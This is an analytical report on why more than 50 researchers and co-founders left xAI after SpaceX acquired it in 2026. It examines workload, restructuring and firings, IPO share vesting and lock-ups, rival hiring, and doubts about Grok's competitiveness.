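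It isn't certain that departures rose among ordinary researchers and engineers, because the count starts at the merger and there seems to be no equivalent figure for the months before. eWeek described high turnover over the previous year, which suggests that many people were already leaving. As a rough comparison, the companies with the highest turnover in the 2021 attrition figures lost more than 30% of their staff in six months, or more than 16% over a period as long as The Information's. If xAI lost one in eight of its researchers, that would be high but not unheard of, while one in four would be well above even those companies' rates.

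The co-founders' departures are better evidence that something changed. Four of the eleven left in about the first two and a half years of the company, and the other seven left in February and March 2026. That pattern would be very unlikely if conditions had stayed the same.

Accumulated exhaustion seems unlikely to explain the timing of the co-founders' exits. They all started in 2023, so they might have reached their limits at around the same time even if the workload never changed. But the first four exits were spread over a year and a half, and it would be quite a coincidence if the other seven co-founders all wore out within two months of each other, just after a merger. Exhaustion also explains the timing less well for the rest of the staff, who joined at different times.

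Musk "dialled up the pressure" after the merger as he tried to meet a June date for the listing, according to Ars Technica's *Staff complain that xAI is flailing because of constant upheaval* (2026), which carried the Financial Times's March report. The report cites several people familiar with Musk's decisions, and its account is consistent with his public aim of catching up in coding by the middle of the year. eWeek adds that Zhang and Zihang Dai resigned after Musk raised the company's poor performance at an all-staff meeting.

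If the pressure rose, it probably didn't come mainly from longer hours, because someone already working 120 hours a week has only 48 left for sleep and everything else. Musk could more easily have set harder targets or punished people more for missing them. Deadlines would then explain the exits in March and later better than overwork does, although there is less direct testimony about deadlines.

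New pressure after the merger doesn't explain the first exits. Tony Wu and Ba, both co-founders, announced theirs within eight days of the acquisition, which left very little time for such pressure to make them quit. The tensions over model performance that the Financial Times linked to Ba's resignation had probably started earlier. From March onwards, Musk's managers were also firing people, some of whom might otherwise have resigned.

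## Restructuring: reorganisation, audits and dismissals

The company initiated some of the departures, which long hours and tight deadlines can't directly explain. In the months after the merger, Musk reorganised xAI's teams, brought in managers from his other companies to review its staff, and gave some of its top jobs to people from SpaceX.

### Four groups in February

Musk presented the first reorganisation at a staff meeting on 11 February, nine days after SpaceX announced the purchase, and made the meeting public on X. The four new groups (Grok's chatbot and voice, coding, Imagine and Macrohard) all worked on products. The plan had no separate group for reasoning, which was Tony Wu's field, or for research and safety, which was Jimmy Ba's. Their work may have continued inside the four groups, but it's not obvious what job either man would have had.

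The same day, in the X post about "parting ways with some people", Musk said the reorganisation had happened "a few days ago". Gairola (2026) noted in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* that Musk didn't say how many people had left or whether they had left voluntarily. Musk also wrote that xAI was "hiring aggressively". He told staff that the reorganisation was meant to help the company "to be more effective" at its larger size, according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026).

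Toby Pohlen left a few weeks after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard, and by mid-March xAI had reportedly paused the project, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Guodong Zhang, the head of Imagine, left on 12 March, by which time the coding group was also in trouble.

### The March audit

Musk had reportedly criticised the coding team at a staff meeting in February for doing worse than its competitors. The managers from SpaceX and Tesla who then carried out the audit and the firings were on temporary transfer from their usual jobs, according to Hwang's summary of the Financial Times's report for the South Korean site Digital Today. The Financial Times called these managers "fixers".

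They looked especially closely at the quality of xAI's training data. A coding model learns largely from examples of code and from exercises that software marks automatically. If the examples are full of bugs, or the software marks wrong answers as right, the model learns to write bad code. The Financial Times reported that poor data was a key reason xAI's coding products had fallen behind Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

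Poor data is hard to blame on individuals, because the fault could lie with the people who collected it, the people who approved it or a manager who gave them too little time. An outsider doing a quick review could easily blame the wrong person. But Tesla trains its own AI models for self-driving cars, so some of the reviewers, whom the published accounts don't name, may have known a lot about training data.

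On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". He didn't specify in the post whether he meant the software, the structure or the staff. The Next Web (2026) took the remark as an admission that the coding tools didn't work, and argued that it seemed to vindicate the co-founders who had left. Researchers have little reason to stay and rebuild a product they made if their boss thinks it has failed.

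Some people may have felt that way in March. But if xAI was badly built, Musk could also have blamed the people who built it and wanted to replace them. His remark fits employees wanting to leave about as well as it fits Musk wanting them gone.

xAI doesn't seem to have been trying to shrink, at least in coding. Its recruiters often offered previously rejected candidates more money than before, and the two engineers from Cursor went to work on Grok Code Fast, one of its coding products. So although the press wrote about "job cuts", many of the spring removals were probably firings in the strict sense, where the company wanted a different person in the job. It must have cut some jobs outright as well, because The Information listed layoffs separately from firings.

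### New leaders from SpaceX

xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left in April, when Michael Nicolls of Starlink took over as president, according to an organisation chart that The Information updated on 7 May. The co-founders who had left by then included Ross Nordeen, who had worked as Musk's de facto chief of staff.

On 8 June, four days before SpaceX listed, an internal note announced that the Starlink engineer Jack Garabedian would take over the human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The team includes hundreds of specialists who teach Grok about subjects such as finance and science. Garabedian, who had been at SpaceX since 2021, replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. This change doesn't necessarily add to the number of departures, because Pasini could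 have lost the post and stayed at the company.

A change of leadership can also lead people nobody wanted to remove to resign. Engineers who had earned one boss's trust have to earn the next one's, and the new boss may know more about rockets and satellites than about language models. Staff complained to the Financial Times that the upheaval was hurting morale and holding xAI back.

Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit just before the merger, told NBC News that the deal had prompted some employees to reconsider their jobs. He argued that a small AI company could grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company", Newser reported. Kazemi was partly speaking for other people, and he left too early to be among the 50. But employees who shared his view could have left because of the merger even if they liked their boss and their hours.

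### How many of the 50 the company removed

Someone who thinks the restructuring explains most of the exits has to show three things:

1. The company removed people after the merger.
2. The count of more than 50 includes people it removed.
3. Those people make up much of the count.

There is good evidence that the company removed people. Musk said so in February, and in March the Financial Times reported firings, citing sources much less friendly to him.

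The count also includes some of the people who were dismissed, since The Information's sources listed layoffs and firings among the exits. Many of those removed in the March audit had probably worked on Grok, because the audit focused on coding and training data. The people removed in February are less certain to be in the count, because Musk referred to them only as "some people" and they could have worked in sales or at X.

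No one has established that layoffs and firings account for many of the 50 departures. The Information referred to layoffs, firings and voluntary departures in the plural, which taken literally means at least two of each. The company could therefore have removed anywhere from four to 48 of the 50 people.

Other reports don't narrow down the number of dismissals much. The Financial Times said the reviewers had dismissed "several" employees. Futurism's headline in March called the layoffs "sweeping", and eWeek wrote that major job cuts were "expected across the board", but neither gave a number.

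Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI removed six Grok researchers and engineers in February and eight in March. That would be 14 of the 50, or 28%. Removals would reach half of the total only if the company had removed another 11 people without the press noticing. That's possible, because reporters rarely hear when a company fires one engineer.

The hires that The Information found at other companies might put an upper limit on how many people the company removed. If about 20 of the 50 went to rivals and all of them had resigned, the company removed at most about 30. But rivals may also have hired researchers who had been fired, so this limit isn't firm.

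Some people would have resigned without any restructuring. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus* that researchers often moved between AI labs or started companies in those months, although the scale of the exits at xAI was unusual. A reasonable guess is that the company removed between 10 and 25 of the 50, but the public evidence can't rule out as few as five or as many as 35.

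### The merger and the coding product

The company forced out some employees because of Grok's poor performance at coding, and others possibly because of the merger.

Mergers often lead to layoffs because the combined company has duplicate staff in areas such as finance, legal and recruitment. Armstrong's exit might be an example, since SpaceX didn't need two chief financial officers, though his reasons aren't public. The people who built Grok overlapped much less with SpaceX's staff, because SpaceX had no chatbot of its own. Musk said he wanted the merger in order to build data centres in orbit, which doesn't require fewer AI researchers.

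The Financial Times said the coding product triggered the March cuts. Musk could probably have ordered the same audit even if SpaceX had never bought xAI. He already controlled the company, and Tesla sent managers even though it wasn't part of the merger. He had also been mixing staff from his companies for some time. *xAI* (Wayt, 2025), an organisation chart from the previous November, listed senior engineers and advisers with experience at Musk's other companies among the people who reported to him.

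The cause of the February removals is less clear. The reorganisation came so soon after the merger that the two were probably connected, and Musk was about to present the combined company to investors. But he attributed the reorganisation to xAI's growth and the need for speed, and he had been unhappy with Grok's progress before the merger. He was also frustrated that too few people were using xAI's "companions", AI characters that users can chat with, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). He might therefore have reorganised the company even without the merger.

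A sentence such as "more than 50 people have left since SpaceX acquired xAI" is easy to misread, because the acquisition is only the date when the count starts. Some of those people may have lost their jobs because a coding model wrote bad code, which may have had very little to do with the merger.

### Wu, Zhang and Dai

Tony Wu, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai were co-founders, so they aren't among the 50. Although reporters paid much more attention to them than to ordinary engineers, it's still unclear how voluntary their departures were.

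Wu announced his resignation on 9 February. Two days later Musk wrote about parting ways with people, which Newser took to mean that the recent exits, including Wu's, had been necessary. Musk didn't name Wu and could have been referring to other employees.

The order of events might help explain Wu's resignation, but the accounts differ. Bloomberg reported that Musk restructured xAI after Wu and Ba left. Musk said the reorganisation happened "a few days ago", which could place it before Wu's announcement. If the reorganisation came first, Wu may have resigned because he had lost his role or expected to lose it. If Wu resigned first, Musk may have reorganised partly because he had to replace two senior people.

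In a chart from late November, Wayt described Wu and Zhang as two of the most important people at xAI and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. If Musk pushed Wu out, he changed his mind about him in less than three months. That would fit Wayt's observation that the list of people reporting to Musk often changed. Still, Wu's exit is best described as a resignation, because Wu called it one and nobody has reported that Musk told him to go.

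There is more evidence that Musk pushed Zhang out, because two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that he had lost his duties.

It is less clear whether Dai resigned or was pushed out. Babu wrote that Musk had pushed out more co-founders, but said only that Dai had reportedly "left". Hwang wrote that Musk had dismissed several co-founders, but that Dai had "resigned". eWeek called Dai's and Zhang's exits resignations. All three were summarising the Financial Times, so their accounts differ because of paraphrasing, not separate evidence.

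None of these accounts describes any action Musk took against Dai in particular, such as taking away his duties. Dai had publicly admitted that xAI was behind in coding. He may have expected to take some of the blame, or he may have agreed with Musk about the problem and left for another reason.

### Pressured resignation

An ultimatum to resign by Friday or be fired is the clearest sign of a pressured resignation, because the company has already decided that the employee will leave.

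Zhang's exit probably qualifies, because a boss who takes away a senior person's main duties usually knows they will probably leave. However, Musk may have been content for Zhang to stay in a smaller job.

An engineer who sees the auditors fire two colleagues might start applying for other jobs and then leave. This is a pressured resignation only if the engineer had signs of being next, such as a bad review. General fear of cuts isn't enough, because otherwise almost every resignation after the audit would count, and the term would no longer separate people the company wanted to lose from people it wanted to keep.

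The Information remarked that Musk either fires people or makes them miserable until they quit. If he makes life hard for people because he wants them out, their resignations are pressured. If he only wants more work from them and they burn out, they have resigned over working conditions. Employees might have the same experience in both cases, so outsiders couldn't distinguish the two without knowing what Musk wanted.

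US employment law has a narrower concept called constructive discharge. A court can treat a resignation as a dismissal if working conditions were so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to quit. Many pressured resignations wouldn't meet that standard. Someone who leaves quietly after a demotion may have no legal claim, even if they left because their boss wanted them to.

Musk looks better if he chose who left, but employees benefit from saying they resigned, because a future employer may wonder why xAI fired them.

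These incentives sometimes reverse. A company may prefer to record a resignation if it would otherwise owe severance pay or risk a lawsuit. An employee may prefer a layoff because it can bring severance pay or grounds to sue, and because it carries less stigma than a firing. So Musk may not always exaggerate the number of dismissals, and employees may not always hide them.

Any breakdown of the 50 exits could depend heavily on whether people who resigned under pressure are counted as having resigned or as having been pushed out. Suppose 20 people resigned freely, the company openly removed 15, and the other 15 resigned under pressure. Someone at the company could accurately say that it had pushed out 30 people, or 60%, while someone speaking for the employees could accurately say that 35 had resigned, or 70%.

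### The Grok Imagine layoffs

SpaceXAI laid off around 60 Grok Imagine staff in November 2026. It kept a few employees to maintain the product, which stayed open to users but had no dedicated development team, according to *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面). The company was now prioritising its AI coding tools and Grok Bot, an AI agent.

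The layoffs show that Musk's AI business was willing to cut most of a team very quickly, even one that had been a quarter of his plan nine months earlier. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the company also removed a substantial number of people in the spring.

The November layoffs can't explain why people left in the spring. Those who resigned then couldn't have known about them, although some may have feared something similar. The November layoffs and the March audit also seem to have had different causes. The Imagine staff seem to have lost their jobs in November because their product had become less important to the company, so even an excellent engineer could be laid off. In March, coding was so important that Musk brought in managers from two other companies to find out who was doing it badly, and engineers could lose their jobs in that audit even though their group was favoured.

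If xAI did remove most of the 50 people who left earlier, it probably did so a few at a time, though the evidence for this is slight. The Information learned of the Imagine layoffs within about a week and could say how many people were affected. Its reporters were already following xAI's staff closely in the spring, so they would probably have heard if the company had laid off 25 or 30 Grok researchers at once. No such report seems to have appeared.

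## The IPO: selling shares and pressure before the listing

People who blame the IPO for the departures may mean that employees left because they could sell their shares, or expected to be able to soon (the cash-out explanation). They may instead mean that Musk and his managers cut staff and set harsher deadlines to get SpaceX ready to list in June (the pressure explanation). Evidence for one explanation does little to support the other, because cashing out could only tempt employees who had been at xAI long enough to own valuable stock. Pressure could also drive out people who owned none, and it could lead to firings as well as resignations.

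### How xAI's staff earned and sold shares

AI companies pay their engineers partly in stock, often as options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share once they have worked at the company long enough.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several vesting schedules but does not specify which applied to xAI's engineers. Under one, a quarter of the grant vests after a year and the rest vests in installments every three months until the end of the fourth year. Under another, the first eighth vests after six months. An employee who leaves normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

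Some private companies also require a sale or IPO before RSUs vest, which gives their staff a strong reason to wait for an IPO. X granted RSUs with this condition to all its employees in March 2023, but removed the condition in 2025. The filing also mentions xAI RSUs that had vested by the time of the merger, so at least some of xAI's staff didn't need a listing to earn their shares.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so SpaceX's employees mostly relied on its tender offers. In 2025 SpaceX bought back $522 million of stock from current and former employees, but only shares they had held for more than six months.

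### What happened to xAI shares in the merger

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. On 4 May SpaceX split each of its shares into five, so one old xAI share now equals about 0.72 of a SpaceX share.

Unvested awards converted at the same ratio and stayed unvested, so employees with unvested RSUs had to keep working to earn them. Some companies instead speed up vesting when they are sold. One of xAI's customers held warrants (rights to buy shares) with a clause of that kind, and the merger turned all of them into fully vested SpaceX stock.

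People with vested options or RSUs could instead take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, reported that "some xAI executives" could do this. The filing offers the choice more broadly, to holders of vested options and RSUs and to any "eligible service provider" who owned common stock. The Decoder, citing an email the Wall Street Journal had obtained, also reported that employees could sell their shares back to the company.

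SpaceX paid out $2.95 billion in cash under the merger terms. Some of that may have gone to people at X, and a few large holders may have received much of it. Even so, the payout means that many of the people who built Grok could probably take cash in February and leave without waiting for the IPO.

The cash was equivalent to about $105 per SpaceX share after the split, well above the roughly $84 SpaceX had aimed for in a December share sale. But SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, dated 5 June, gave an expected IPO price of $135. Anyone who took the cash in February received about 22% less than that, so employees who expected a successful listing had a good reason to keep their stock.

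xAI's staff may have had one other chance to sell, between January and March, when SpaceX bought back $1.4 billion of stock from current and former employees and outside investors. Some of those purchases may have come before the merger, and it's unclear whether xAI's former shareholders could take part. There seems to have been no other tender offer for xAI's staff before the listing.

### The lock-up

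A lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling immediately after an IPO. It usually lasts 180 days, and when it ends, a lot of stock tends to reach the market at once and push the price down, according to Fortune (2026). Airbnb, Reddit and some other technology companies have reduced this effect by shortening the lock-up or releasing shares in stages.

SpaceX also chose to let shareholders sell in stages. Musk can't sell for 366 days, and some other large shareholders agreed to wait longer to sell part of their stock. The schedule below applies to the remaining shareholders, presumably including most of xAI's current and former staff.

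| When | How much of a holding becomes free to sell |
|---|---|
| After the results for April to June | 20%, plus 10% if the share price has stayed at least 30% above the IPO price |
| 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135 days after the prospectus | 7% each time |
| After the results for July to September | 28% |
| 180 days after the prospectus | The rest |

The 180 days end in the second week of December 2026. An engineer who left in April therefore couldn't sell shares on the stock exchange on listing day and had to wait at least until SpaceX published its second-quarter results. An engineer who stayed had to wait just as long to sell shares that had already vested.

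BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported the early releases from the lock-up on 22 May, eight days after The Information published its count of departures. The people in that count probably didn't know the terms when they decided to leave, and the obvious assumption was the usual 180 days.

SpaceX set aside up to 5% of the IPO shares for certain employees and for executives' friends and family, with no lock-up, so they could sell immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026). But they had to pay the IPO price for these shares, so the scheme offered a chance of a quick profit and didn't help anyone sell the stock they had earned at xAI.

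### An illustrative example

Two hypothetical engineers each received 60,000 xAI RSUs on joining. The merger and the share split turned each grant into 42,990 SpaceX RSUs, worth about $5.8 million at $135 a share. A quarter of the grant vests after a year and the rest every three months over the next three years. One engineer joined on 1 April 2024, so half of the grant has vested by April 2026. The other joined on 1 July 2025 and has no vested shares yet. Both are deciding whether to leave in early April or stay until 1 July, just after the listing.

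| | Joined April 2024 | Joined July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps after leaving in April | $2.9 million | Nothing |
| Gives up by leaving in April | $2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Earns in stock by staying until 1 July | $363,000 | $1.45 million |

The engineer who joined in 2024 keeps $2.9 million of stock, and can sell it on the same dates, whether they stay or leave. Because an IPO is coming, the engineer can expect to sell on the open market rather than depend on SpaceX's next tender offer, which could exclude former employees. Staying another three months would still bring in $363,000, but that matters less to someone who already has millions.

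The engineer who joined in 2025 gives up the whole grant by leaving in April, less than three months before the first 25% vests. The IPO makes this loss more painful, because the grant was worth about $4.5 million at the merger price but is worth $1.3 million more at the IPO price and will soon be much easier to sell.

A coming IPO therefore makes it easier for people with a lot of vested stock to leave, and more expensive for people with very little. The division isn't exact, because the engineer who joined in 2024 also has unvested shares that rise in value. A competitor can also reduce the loss for people in either group by offering to replace the stock they would give up.

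Many private companies give former employees only about 90 days to use their vested options. To use them, they have to buy the shares, and they often owe tax as well. If xAI set a similar deadline, an engineer with valuable options but little cash had a reason to stay until the shares were easier to sell.

### Whether people left to cash out

For the cash-out explanation to account for many of the 50 exits, three things have to be true:

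1. Many of the people who left owned valuable vested stock.
2. They could sell it, or expected to be able to before long.
3. They would have stayed, at least for longer, if they couldn't.

The first is plausible for people who joined early. xAI's Series B investors paid $11.97 a share, and by the merger a share was worth more than six times as much. Juntang Zhuang, the head of pre-training, had worked on a model that came out in 2024, so a good part of his first grant had probably vested. But xAI only started operating in March 2023, and anyone who joined in the second half of 2025 may have had almost nothing vested. It isn't public how long the 50 had been there.

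The second is well supported, because of the cash offer in February and the IPO in June.

The third motive, cashing out, has very little support. Bellan raised it only as a possibility and didn't cite anyone who had left for that reason. The best evidence is still The Decoder's report about people starting companies with money from the merger.

That report also suggests that the merger may have mattered more than the IPO. If money explains the early exits, the cash offer is a more likely reason than a listing four months away. Someone who took the cash in February could start a company in March, but anyone who kept the stock had to wait until the summer to sell any of it on the exchange.

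The cash-out explanation fits the co-founders better than it fits most of the staff. If they had ordinary four-year grants dating from March 2023, the seven who left in February and March 2026 would have earned almost three quarters of their stock and given up about a year's worth. Musk may have given them quite different terms, though.

Unvested stock doesn't keep everyone from leaving, either. In 2025 the combined companies cancelled 24 million RSUs, while 51 million vested. Many of those cancelled probably belonged to people who left or lost their jobs before vesting, though the figure covers SpaceX and X as well as xAI.

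If people were waiting to sell, some should have left after June, as the lock-up released their shares. Those who feared that SpaceX might penalise them for leaving early would be the most likely to do this, because its 2024 terms let it buy back former employees' shares. The press does not seem to have reported a wave of resignations in those months. The Grok Imagine layoffs in November don't count, because the company imposed them. This is only weak evidence against the cash-out explanation, because the people keenest to go may already have left by May, and the lock-up doesn't release the last shares until December.

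### Research on departures around IPOs

The best-known study of how IPOs affect inventors is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), which used patents to follow inventors at US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Bernstein compared companies that completed their IPOs with companies that filed and then withdrew, because listed and private companies differ in many other ways that would make a simple comparison misleading.

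Companies that withdraw their IPO filings may be weaker than those that go public, so Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq stock index to separate the effect of listing from the quality of the company. When the index falls in the two months after a company files, the company is more likely to withdraw, even if nothing about its research has changed. He found that inventors were more likely to leave companies that went public, and that the quality of the companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. The inventors who stayed also produced less influential patents. The newly public companies hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

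This makes it more believable that an IPO can cause skilled people to leave. But Bernstein measured what happened after companies listed, and all 50 people left xAI before SpaceX listed. Based on his results, we would expect more exits in the second half of 2026, but they are less useful for explaining the exits in the spring.

They also don't show that people left for the money. Bernstein found weaker effects at companies whose managers were better protected from shareholders, which suggests that market pressure on managers was part of the cause. Musk is about as protected as a chief executive can be. He held 85% of SpaceX's votes before the IPO, and under the company's rules nobody can remove him without approval from the holders of a class of stock that he almost entirely owns. If his managers behaved differently because of the listing, it was probably because he wanted them to.

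### Pressure to be ready for June

The main evidence that he did want this is the Financial Times's March report, which linked the extra pressure on xAI to the June target for the listing. No other reporting directly connects the date to how he treated the staff. The report came out at about the same time as the March cuts, so its sources were describing something still going on.

Musk had an obvious motive. xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation, and its coding product was behind its competitors'. Investors were likely to ask about both. In April SpaceX also sought outside help with coding, agreeing to work with the startup Cursor on improving Grok. The deal gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, starting seven trading days after the IPO or on 30 September, whichever came first.

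It's less likely that managers removed people to make the accounts look better. If each of the 50 cost SpaceX $1 million a year in cash (an invented figure), losing all of them would save $12.5 million a quarter. That is less than 0.5% of the $3.5 billion SpaceX spent on research and development in the first three months of 2026, which was more than twice as much as a year earlier. A company trying to impress investors by cutting costs would have started with its data centres.

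The accounts don't show a large layoff programme either. When companies plan one, they usually record severance pay and similar costs as restructuring charges. SpaceX recorded $487 million of these in 2025, all connected with job cuts at X. In the first quarter of 2026 the total was slightly below zero, a credit of $11 million. A few individual firings might never appear as restructuring charges, so this is compatible with the dismissals in February and March. But it would be surprising if SpaceX had carried out mass layoffs with normal severance pay in that quarter.

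An IPO also gives managers a reason to keep people. Investors don't like to see a company's researchers leave, so a cautious chief executive might put off firings until after the listing. Musk evidently didn't wait, since he was still changing the leadership of Grok's training staff in the week SpaceX listed. Either he thought better products would impress investors more than a stable team, or he wasn't thinking much about investors.

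It's hard to tell how much of the pressure came from the IPO and how much from Musk's wish to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Either would lead him to demand better models quickly, and he was already unhappy with Grok before the merger. If the IPO was the main reason, the pressure should have eased after 12 June. The Grok Imagine layoffs five months later suggest that Musk was still willing to make drastic changes, but a listed company has to publish results every quarter, and those deadlines may have replaced the IPO as a source of pressure.

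The June IPO date probably added some urgency to demands that Musk would have made anyway. That could have contributed to exits from March onwards, especially if it made training deadlines less realistic. However, nobody who left has publicly blamed the listing. The Information's sources complained about overwork and deadlines, but are not reported as blaming the IPO for either.

### What SpaceX told investors about the departures

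SOC Investment Group sent its complaint to the chairman and commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, four days after the listing. According to Bloomberg, the group objected that SpaceX's filing described the merger among the important events since the end of 2025 but didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. The filing also left out Musk's post about rebuilding xAI from its foundations.

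SOC argued that these events might call for an impairment test, which checks whether an asset is still worth the amount recorded in the company's accounts. If it isn't, the company has to write down the asset and report a loss. SOC said SpaceX hadn't discussed whether to test xAI's assets for impairment.

SOC owned no SpaceX stock but was a committed critic of the company, and had previously warned investors that its governance made managers hard to hold to account. SOC's motives don't matter much here, though, because anyone can check whether the filing mentions the co-founders.

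The accounting argument is weaker than it may sound, because the $250 billion price never appeared as an asset that SpaceX might have to write down. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX kept xAI's assets in its accounts at their old values and recorded no new goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays above the value of a company's identifiable assets. SpaceX did have $11.7 billion of older goodwill at the end of March, and it recorded no impairment charge for the first quarter. SOC could still be right that SpaceX should have explained why it recorded no charge.

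The complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on the accounting. Someone deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares might well want to know that every co-founder of its AI business except Musk had left. SpaceX could reply that none of the co-founders who left was an executive officer of SpaceX, and that newspapers had widely covered their departures. SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company.

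The filing warns that combining businesses "is inherently complex, costly and time-consuming". Its line about personnel changes and restructurings presents them as the company's own decisions, which fits Musk's account of the February exits. But lawyers choose such phrases because they are broad, and this one would cover a resignation about as well as a firing. An investor who read only the filing would learn that SpaceX was changing its AI staff, but not that more than 50 of the people who built Grok had left, or why.

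## Offers from rival laboratories and doubts about Grok

In its IPO filing, SpaceX gave competition for skilled people as a general reason for staff turnover. It wrote that a tight labour market had "adversely impacted our ability to recruit qualified personnel", especially in AI, and that it had lost new employees to competitors before its spending on recruiting and training them paid off. It also warned that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" as it tried to expand the AI business.

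Risk warnings usually concern things that might happen, but the statements about recruiting and lost employees describe things that already had, so they carry some weight as evidence. They are also convenient for SpaceX, because they attribute the losses to a tight labour market rather than to the company. Every AI company was hiring in the same market, which helps explain why people who wanted to leave xAI could find other jobs, but not why xAI would lose more people than its competitors.

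### Where people went

Meta had hired at least 11 researchers and engineers from xAI since February, and Thinking Machines Lab at least seven, according to Ashraf's summary of The Information's report. Anthropic had hired at least two since January, so those two may have left xAI before the merger.

Even if all 20 belong in the count, they make up at most 40% of it. Some of the other 30 or more joined other AI labs or started companies, but Ashraf doesn't say how many. The 20 may not be typical either, because reporters can trace someone who moves to Meta much more easily than someone who is resting or looking for work after being fired. A new hire's colleagues know about the move, and the new hire usually updates an online profile.

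Meta hired about 22% of the people who left xAI (11 of 50), close to its share from Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports, using figures from the data company Zeki, that Meta took 21% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. So Meta was probably hiring heavily from several labs, regardless of what was wrong at xAI. Anthropic took 25% of the people who left DeepMind but only about 4% of those who left xAI, unless The Information missed many of its hires.

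### What a better offer can explain

A new employer's name doesn't show why someone left the old one. Three engineers could all start at Meta in April. One might have been content at xAI until a recruiter offered double the pay, another might have lost their job in the March audit, and the third might have been exhausted and applying for jobs since Christmas. Only the first would have left because of Meta's offer, but all three would be counted among the 11.

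The offers themselves were good. Ashraf writes that Meta and Thinking Machines were offering "substantial compensation packages", though without amounts.

Rival offers make the timing harder to explain, because competitors were hiring xAI's staff long before the merger. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024 and Mike Liberatore in 2025. If offers caused the increase in exits from February, either the offers got better or staff became more willing to accept them. Both seem plausible. The departure of seven co-founders in two months gave recruiters an obvious reason to contact those founders' former teams.

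People who leave also recruit their old colleagues, so one resignation can lead to several more even if nothing else about the job changes. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers leaving DeepMind to start companies were "bringing some of their friends with them". This also happened on at least a small scale at xAI, where a former employee launched Nuraline with others from the company.

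DeepMind also lost many prominent researchers, without a merger or Elon Musk in charge. In June its Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before their IPOs. Some of xAI's researchers would probably have left in 2026 regardless of who owned the company.

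### Doubts that Grok could catch up

The two former employees who spoke to The Verge in February thought xAI was too busy copying its competitors to overtake them. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), one said the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said it worked very fast but never made a model that was a clear step beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. The other said xAI took almost no risks and wouldn't try anything that hadn't been done before.

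If they were right, Musk's argument that the fastest lab eventually leads had a flaw, because a lab that spends its time repeating what OpenAI did a year ago can work extremely hard and still be a year behind. The first source added that leaders disagreed about which features mattered most, and that the infighting sometimes delayed the work.

Some of the former employees who are identified by name also wanted to do something new. Vahid Kazemi wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", and another wanted to build something to speed up science. Kazemi's complaint applies to the whole industry, so it better explains why someone would start a company than why they would join a rival such as Meta.

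Doubts about Grok don't explain the known destinations very well. A researcher who left because Grok was behind would presumably prefer a lab that was ahead, and in the spring of 2026 that meant OpenAI, Anthropic or Google more than Meta, which was also trying to catch up. Most of the people The Information traced went to Meta or to a young startup. Better pay, or a wish to get away from xAI, would explain those moves at least as well. This evidence is weak, though, because the leading labs turn away many applicants, and some of the untraced people may have gone to OpenAI.

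### Doubts that Musk still meant to compete

Employees can put up with being behind more easily if their company is clearly trying to catch up. By May, xAI's staff had two reasons to wonder whether xAI was trying.

One source of doubt about Grok was the loss of people from the pre-training team, including its lead, Juntang Zhuang. All later training builds on pre-training, so a lab that wants to lead has to keep pre-training better models. People who have done it before know which settings failed and what to do when a run on tens of thousands of chips goes wrong, and they rarely write all of this down.

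If that team shrinks and the company doesn't quickly rebuild it, the remaining staff may conclude that management now cares more about products or plans to rely on models built elsewhere. Researchers who joined to build leading models would then have less reason to stay. But the team's size before and after these exits isn't public, and nobody who left seems to have publicly cited this as a reason.

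The other was the deal with Anthropic on 6 May. SpaceX agreed to provide all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Peers, in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, noted that companies with leading models need all the computing power they can get and constantly try to rent more. A lab that rents out an entire data centre to a competitor therefore looks as if it has too few customers to need the chips, or no plans to train models that would use them.

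xAI did have few customers. Downloads of Grok had fallen by more than half from their January peak of 20 million, and in a survey of 260,000 Americans only 0.174% paid for it, compared with 6% for ChatGPT, according to Krietzberg, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*. The spare capacity could therefore reflect low demand for Grok without saying much about Musk's plans for training.

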